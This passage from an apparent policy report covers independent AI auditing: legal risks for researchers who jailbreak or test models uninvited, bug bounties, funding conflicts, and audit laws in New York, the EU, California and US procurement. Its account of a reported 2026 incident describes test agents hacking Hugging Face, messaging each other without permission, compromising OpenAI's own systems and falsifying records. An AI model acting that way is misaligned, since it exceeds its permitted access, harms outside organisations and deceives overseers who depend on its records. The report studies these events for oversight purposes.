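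Even the US institute's early access was voluntary at first. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) explained that the agreements the two companies signed with it in August 2024 were not legally binding.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a company's system uninvited are the most independent auditors, but they run the greatest legal risk. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or produce harmful content, which many safety tests involve. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often ruled out such research, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*. Companies that suspended a researcher's account often had no formal process for justifying the decision or hearing an appeal. Researchers who need the same account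 for other work may avoid risky tests even if they don't expect a lawsuit.

The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of film frames, and published the results with the scientist Gary Marcus in January 2024. Southen reported that Midjourney banned his account, then two more that he opened to continue the work.

Breaking a company's terms of use could once have looked like a crime in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, although the sites' terms forbade false information. They feared prosecution and challenged the law in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), federal judge John Bates ruled that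 breaking a public website's terms would not by itself violate the Act, and he dismissed the case because the researchers' plan was not a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, holding that it doesn't cover someone who misuses information they are entitled to access.

These rulings help auditors who use invented names to sign up for a chatbot and compare how it treats men and women, but they don't stop the company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract. They also leave some doubt about jailbreaks, since a company could argue that its safeguards are a technical barrier rather than a written rule. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research, and a later administration could change the policy.

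In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). Because a company can't tell from a request for a bomb recipe whether the sender is a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals against suspensions. Advance vetting protects the company better, but it lets whoever does the vetting exclude critics and makes unannounced tests harder.

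More than 200 researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, the letter warned AI companies not to copy social media platforms, many of which had in effect banned research meant to hold them to account. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop seven months later where experts were still calling for such protections. They pointed out that software security already had legal protections, reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

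Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal, mainly through bounties. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat its biological safeguards on a whole set of questions. It chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements, so they could test the safeguards but not publish their findings. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

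The legal protections lawmakers have created for outside researchers mostly cover those who look for security holes. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt such research under strict conditions. In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office rejected the request in October 2024, largely because it thought companies' control of their own platforms was a bigger obstacle to this testing than the law.

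### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

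On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models and their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI also set the study period, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the unauthorised messages that agents had been exchanging during training since May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded from the investigation how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

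On 28 July, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. The investigators got only some of it:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI described as unavailable to its own researchers too |
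| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the place where they exchanged messages |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, a selection that could have left out relevant agents. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the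 board's activity. Auditors who must rely on evidence a company has chosen could use the same kind of check. The return visits led to substantial revisions, so a two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably worse report.

The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They estimate that this use would have cost about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, and it removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI may still have removed details of interest, since METR used similar statements in its earlier report on four companies and admits that they didn't reflect the loss of some interesting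 supporting details.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. Three people couldn't read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, with errors that they didn't notice for some time. Its analysis also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified records in some transcripts, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious. A second model from another company could have provided a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the records with it.

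Despite these limits, the investigation revealed facts that no outsider could have learned from OpenAI's products. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which they had not seen in advance. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's account left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

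Critics mainly objected to the terms. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call it truly independent, since METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill for free credits and access to future incidents. The point about access is stronger. METR had just raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could have paid for $400,000 of computing itself, but only OpenAI can grant access to its internal records. Redwood depends less on developers' goodwill. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, one of its researchers wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

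### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the outside investigators' main technical contact.

The three gave their accounts publicly on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had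 leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She explained that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI says all three fired employees more than once broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies punishing anyone for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

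The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, perhaps for legal reasons, and the employees can't prove what its managers were thinking. Both accounts could be partly true, if Balesni and Korbak shared something they thought the investigation required and OpenAI thought it forbade. In a letter to OpenAI, the three asked it to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and continue open discussion with outside researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and on 9 October it announced it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

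The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less useful, whatever the reasons for them. An embedded evaluator needs employees who will explain what the records mean and point out what is missing. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

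### Who pays the evaluators?

METR is funded mainly by donations. According to CNBC, donors committed $71 million to it over about six months in 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount by advising the European AI Office. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

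METR has ties to the companies it assesses. It uses their models without paying for all the computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

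Accenture's conflict of interest is more conventional. Anthropic pays it directly for the embedded evaluators, and Accenture also does business with Anthropic promoting its products to corporate customers. A harsh report could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

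Caroline Siegel-Singh compared AI evaluators to bond-rating agencies. Until the early 1970s, investors paid these agencies for their opinions on how likely borrowers were to repay. The agencies then began charging bond sellers, and came under pressure to rate generously because a seller could switch to another agency. Moody's gave its top rating to a large number of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis. AI companies can also choose their evaluators. Refusing a fee, as METR does, removes only part of the pressure to be generous, because a company can withdraw access as easily as payment.

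Under pooled funding, companies or governments would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company under assessment would choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. That is a fair description of most tests of unreleased models, but not of all evaluations, since CAISI chose to evaluate DeepSeek.

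The best evidence for pooled funding comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. However, the researchers also had some of the auditors' measurements repeated, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. The experiment therefore supports these measures together, but can't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Checking a pollution reading is also much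 easier than checking a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

A pool would not solve the problem of access unless companies also had to admit the evaluator its managers chose. Those managers could also favour certain evaluators, or avoid those who annoy the pool's contributors.

### Standards for evaluators

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on how AI companies should treat outside evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want companies to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several groups access on the same terms as its own safety staff. Using several groups would make it harder for a company to silence criticism by dropping one. Full editorial control would conflict with the redaction rights OpenAI had over the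 Hugging Face report, unless the letter's supporters accept an exception for trade secrets and dangerous details.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the Forum as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes a list of questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. When SecureBio tested an earlier Astra model for OpenAI, its AEF-1 disclosure stated that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Readers could see from the disclosure how rushed the test was, although the standard didn't get SecureBio more time.

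Government institutes have also written guidance on method. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is for third-party evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has member institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute expects shared methods to make results from different evaluators easier to compare. This would help a buyer choose between two products, but using a shared method doesn't make an evaluator independent.

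The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns policymakers that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Assessors might overlook the main causes of risk or the most serious harms to people. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that, according to the Center's guidance, industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may neglect civil rights. The guidance also warns of "regulatory moats", requirements that large companies can meet more easily than smaller rivals. The Center wants assessors to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology, and to draw on experts in fields such as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity. Few evaluators could meet that standard alone, but they wouldn't need to for a narrower audit,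 such as a city agency's check of advice about rental deposits.

Another approach is to set standards for the people who do the work, as accountancy and medicine do. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) make seven recommendations to policymakers in *Going pro?*, which considers how AI assurance might become a profession. Britain's plan for this is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department proposed to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, as groundwork for certifying or registering auditors later. It also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap and has since left office, so its successor must decide how much of it to carry out. A code of ethics would carry more weight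 if auditors could lose their certification for breaking it, but companies could still hire auditors who never signed a voluntary code.

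## Which laws require outside audits, and have such laws worked?

Few laws require owners of AI systems to allow outside audits. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how well it works, and their findings are mostly discouraging.

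### New York's law on hiring tools

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explained in *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, adds that the auditor must be independent. The employer must also publish a summary of the findings and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice. The employer or the tool's vendor normally pays for the audit.

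For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects / share selected in the group it selects most often.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women. Women's selection rate divided by men's is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. This just meets the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to spot possible discrimination. With so few applicants, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.16, so the tool could be badly biased against women or not biased at all. The city's rules require employers to publish the ratio and the number of applicants, but not a margin of error.

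This is a black-box audit, because the auditor needs only a record of the tool's decisions, and it measures very little. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. *Null Compliance* points out that the audits cover only race and gender, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still do well. A tool can't fail the audit, because the law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some past data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion.

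### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' summary of the research, *New Research*, gives 14 audits and 12 notices for 267 employers. On either count, only about one employer in 20 had published an audit.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether their tools do that. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

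Some employers may also have had an audit done and kept it private. Most published audits showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold, but other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below it, so the researchers suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones. An audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers might reasonably consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish the audit.

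By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools, which would have helped applicants only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the tools.

A December 2025 audit by New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCWP received only two complaints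 in two years, and when the auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools, the city routed only three correctly. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, as the comptroller's office noted in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

An employer who knew how rarely the city checked had little reason to expect a fine, even though a year of using an unaudited tool could cost more than $500,000. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

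Enforcement may be getting stricter. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) now advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The results so far are strong evidence that an audit law fails when hardly anyone enforces it, but much weaker evidence about how a law with regular inspections and fines would work.

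### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation systems. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The company publishes the report without confidential details and sends the full version to the authorities. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

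The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The platforms published them, unlike most employers in New York, probably because the European Commission names each platform that the Act covers and would notice a missing report. Auditors can reach a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each duty. The platforms paid their auditors, but several platforms still received negative conclusions on some duties.

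It is harder to tell whether the audits made the platforms safer. The Act requires companies to reduce "systemic risks" but doesn't define how much reduction is enough. An auditor can confirm that a company has written a risk assessment more easily than judge whether the assessment is right. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from its own investigation rather than from the audits. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared.

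### The EU's rules for advanced models

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. They don't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they search early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find one. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

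While the code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for something very similar in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no assessor. They described the issue as probably the most contentious in the drafting process, with mounting opposition from industry.

The exemption could become a loophole, since a company that offers evaluators too little time or money might find none willing to do the work. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Published scores would make it harder for a company to claim that no qualified evaluator exists. The office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's October report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose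 AI models*, says that evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test models, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial independence, which will be difficult to apply as long as developers pay their own evaluators.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents don't show whether it is complying or if there are signs of systemic risk. It can request access through an API or by other means, including source code, whether or not the company has signed the code of practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access or break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market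 before the rules took effect in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's laws on auditors

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

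On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. Neither forces a company to undergo an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations by 1 January 2028. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes to their funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

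SB 813 explicitly makes hiring one of these organisations voluntary for developers. The main reason to hire one may be legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had the system audited to a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A city agency that tests its chatbot's answers about rental deposits therefore probably doesn't need to register.

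Registered auditors can't audit their own work, or assign someone who worked on the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't look for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The auditor's report has to list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. These details would help readers judge how far to trust the conclusions, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

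Newsom soon decided that the timetable was too slow. After AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, he ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also asked for advice on stronger laws, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed.

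The resulting recommendations, which four outside experts helped develop, came out on 18 November. They would make audits compulsory. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences.

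The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, and it was one of the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

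In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports California's plan and says it would let auditors see all the information and interview all the staff they needed. The state would receive their findings unredacted. Companies would have to prove that they met the standards. If one couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it did.

None of these recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, or within a few months through a special session. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, so even if they all became law, they would not require audits of hiring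 tools or city chatbots.

### Federal proposals and voluntary testing

In July 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require the leading AI developers to disclose more and to undergo third-party audits. MLex (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects, so it could prevent California from adopting its experts' plan. The bill had not advanced by 10 September. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote that month, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

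The federal government runs a voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. According to TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies*, government departments, including the National Security Agency, develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. A developer can ask the government to assess whether its model is above a set threshold. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government doesn't formally approve the model afterwards.

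Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing it might help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But with the benchmark secret, a city agency learns almost nothing from a vendor's statement that its model took part. MLex notes that critics have faulted the administration for keeping details of the scheme private. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks, because Bloomberg reported that the administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back.

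| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, though the Commission can also evaluate other companies' models | Companies that choose to hire an auditor | Developers that volunteer |
| Standard | The Act, the code and the company's own limits on acceptable risk | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | A classified benchmark for hacking ability |
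| Access | "Appropriate" access for evaluators, and up to source code for the Commission | Whatever the company agrees to | The model, for up to 30 days before wider release |
| Who pays | Usually the developer, but the Commission for its own evaluations | The company | The government, for its own testing |
| Who sees the result | The AI Office and the company | The company | The government and the developer |
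| Cost of failure | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the rules | No fine for the company | No penalty |

### Should audits be compulsory?

Soder and Oueslati's best argument for compulsory audits is that many customers lack the bargaining power to demand audits themselves. A large carmaker can refuse to buy a part until the supplier has it certified, but a small company that wants to build a product on a leading AI model has to accept the developer's terms or go without, as do most city agencies. A compulsory audit, which the developer would pay for once, would give all these customers information that none of them could get by negotiating. They would still need to run their own tests, because the instructions, filters and hosting around a model can change its behaviour a great deal.

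They also argue that self-assessment is unreliable, citing the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. Boeing is a good example, because US regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of its aircraft to the company's own employees. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years. Their cases show that a compulsory audit can give false reassurance if the auditor is careless or too close to the client.

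They also argue that EU law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, so it should require the same for powerful AI models. The comparison would be stronger if AI had equally reliable tests. Engineers agree on what a boiler has to withstand and how to test it, but experts disagree about which AI risks matter most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is "notoriously difficult" to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A law that named particular tests could soon be out of date, and companies might use a pass to advertise models as safe.

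Legislators could avoid part of this problem by starting with questions that auditors can already answer. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether it reported all the results, and whether customers get the model it tested. These checks don't require agreement on how to measure a model's danger. But the company or the regulator would still have to decide the most important question, whether the model is safe enough.

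Opponents can also argue that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading developer in depth, and Wiblin, who wants compulsory audits, admits this. If a law required audits immediately, the few good evaluators would have to rush and less competent ones would get work. Soder and Oueslati expect a legal requirement to attract new evaluators and bring down prices, which would help smaller developers most because they can't afford to hire every kind of expert themselves. This seems likely over several years, which is a good reason to announce the requirement well before it takes effect.

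New York's low compliance is a poor guide to whether the leading AI developers would comply with an audit law. The city has thousands of employers, and DCWP doesn't know which of them use hiring tools. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and a regulator would notice if one of them didn't file a report. Gujarat is a more worrying precedent. Factories there submitted the required audits, but they chose and paid the auditors, who greatly understated the pollution.

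## What must companies disclose and allow when they sell AI to governments?

A government can demand things as a customer that it can't demand under existing law. No US federal law makes a developer disclose what its model can do, but an agency can refuse to buy without that disclosure. Once the seller signs, the agency can enforce the promise like any other contract term. A purchasing rule can therefore bind companies that general laws don't cover, such as a reseller too small to fall under California's disclosure law.

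But a company that doesn't want the contract doesn't have to disclose or allow anything under these terms. The terms also normally cover only the product the government buys, so the company can change the public version of the same chatbot without telling anyone. How much a government can demand depends on how badly sellers want its business. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Losing that income would hardly hurt either company, but the discount suggests both wanted the government as a customer for other reasons.

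### The federal memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for how federal agencies buy AI. In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, OMB tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, to favour American AI and to monitor a system's performance during the contract. OMB also asks them to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product they have already bought.

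A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out how agencies should carry out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". It deals specifically with large language models. Models that agencies buy must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' answers. New contracts must include terms on both principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

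Every agency buying a language model has to request four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses;
- a card describing the model, system or data, such as a system card;
- guides for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three, so a seller can meet most of this minimum by sending links.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for a second, "enhanced" set of information. This covers the hidden instructions that guide a model when facts are missing or disputed, the kinds of output that filters block, and any training that took place abroad. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any instructions, filters or further training that a reseller has added. For a chatbot like New York's, the reseller's additions would probably be the most useful to know, because they can change the answers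 and don't appear in the developer's system card.

In his memorandum, Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It is sensible not to demand copies of the weights, but he also didn't ask sellers to let evaluators examine a model on the developer's own computers.

The main criticism of M-26-04 is that vendors assess themselves. They run the bias tests, choose the benchmarks and write the report, and agencies don't have to repeat any of the work or hire an outsider to do it. A defender could reply that vendors know their products best, that many agencies lack staff who could test them, and that lying would be risky. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that knowingly lies about a material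 requirement to get paid may also have to pay three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

These penalties discourage lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie. Agencies must let staff report answers that break the principles. This will expose obvious failures, but people rarely report a wrong answer they believed.

### From documents to tests: the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the federal government use. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (552.239-7001), that would have let the government test AI systems as well as read about them. The government could have run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The seller would have had to supply the necessary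 tools and interfaces.

The tests would therefore have covered the reseller's instructions and filters, and the government could have run them without notice. The draft also classed the government's test questions as government data, which sellers could not use to train models. It did not require the government to reveal its methods. A dishonest seller could still have recognised the questions as they arrived.

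The March draft also required some grey-box access. The system had to summarise the steps between a question and its answer, list the sources it retrieved, and record which model handled the request and why. That record could have helped an agency notice a substituted model, although the seller would have produced the record.

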